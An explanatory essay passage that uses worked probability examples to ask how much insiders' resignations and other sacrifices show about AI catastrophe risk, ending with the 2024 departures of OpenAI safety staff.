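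A larger sacrifice would hardly raise the chance that the person is right. Even if it made the reader certain that the person was sincere, that chance would be only 24%, because 1,200 of the 5,000 sincere people are right. In this example, sacrifice is evidence about the danger only because it helps rule out lies.

Inside knowledge can make a sacrifice stronger evidence that the person is right. Suppose that sincere people who are right have seen alarming evidence at work, and that two in ten of them make a sacrifice instead of one in ten. Then 244 people who are right make a sacrifice, compared with 401 who are wrong. The chance that someone who makes a sacrifice is right rises to 38%, while the chance that they are sincere stays at about 96%.

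Several sacrifices can be much stronger evidence than one. With these numbers, an insider is about 2.4 times as likely to make a sacrifice if the danger is as large as the insider says. If three insiders each study the same danger separately and all make a sacrifice, the chance that they are right rises from 20% to 78%. If two of them merely copied the third's opinion, the chance should stay close to the 38% that follows from one sacrifice.

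The insiders who stayed are also evidence. Suppose that twenty others issued the same warning, had the same access to evidence and kept their jobs. Each of them makes it slightly less likely that the evidence inside was alarming, and together they lower that probability from 78% to 43%. Newspapers report the three resignations but seldom the twenty people who stayed, so readers can easily overestimate how much the resignations show.

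A moderate estimate of the risk can justify a sacrifice, just as it can justify a job in AI safety. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Kokotajlo's of 80% would both justify giving up a fortune. So even a very well-informed person's sacrifice gives little reason to prefer a high estimate to a moderate one. Critics who accept some risk but think 50% is too high can accept that every sacrifice described here was sincere.

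Real resignations are only partly independent of one another. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's count that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months, as of August 2024. They knew more about the company than almost any outsider, and so many departures at once suggest that something there had gone wrong. But they had worked together and been through the same disputes with the same managers. Some also stayed in the industry, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence and joined Anthropic the month he left. Their departures are better evidence about how OpenAI was treating safety in 2024 than about the chance of a catastrophe.
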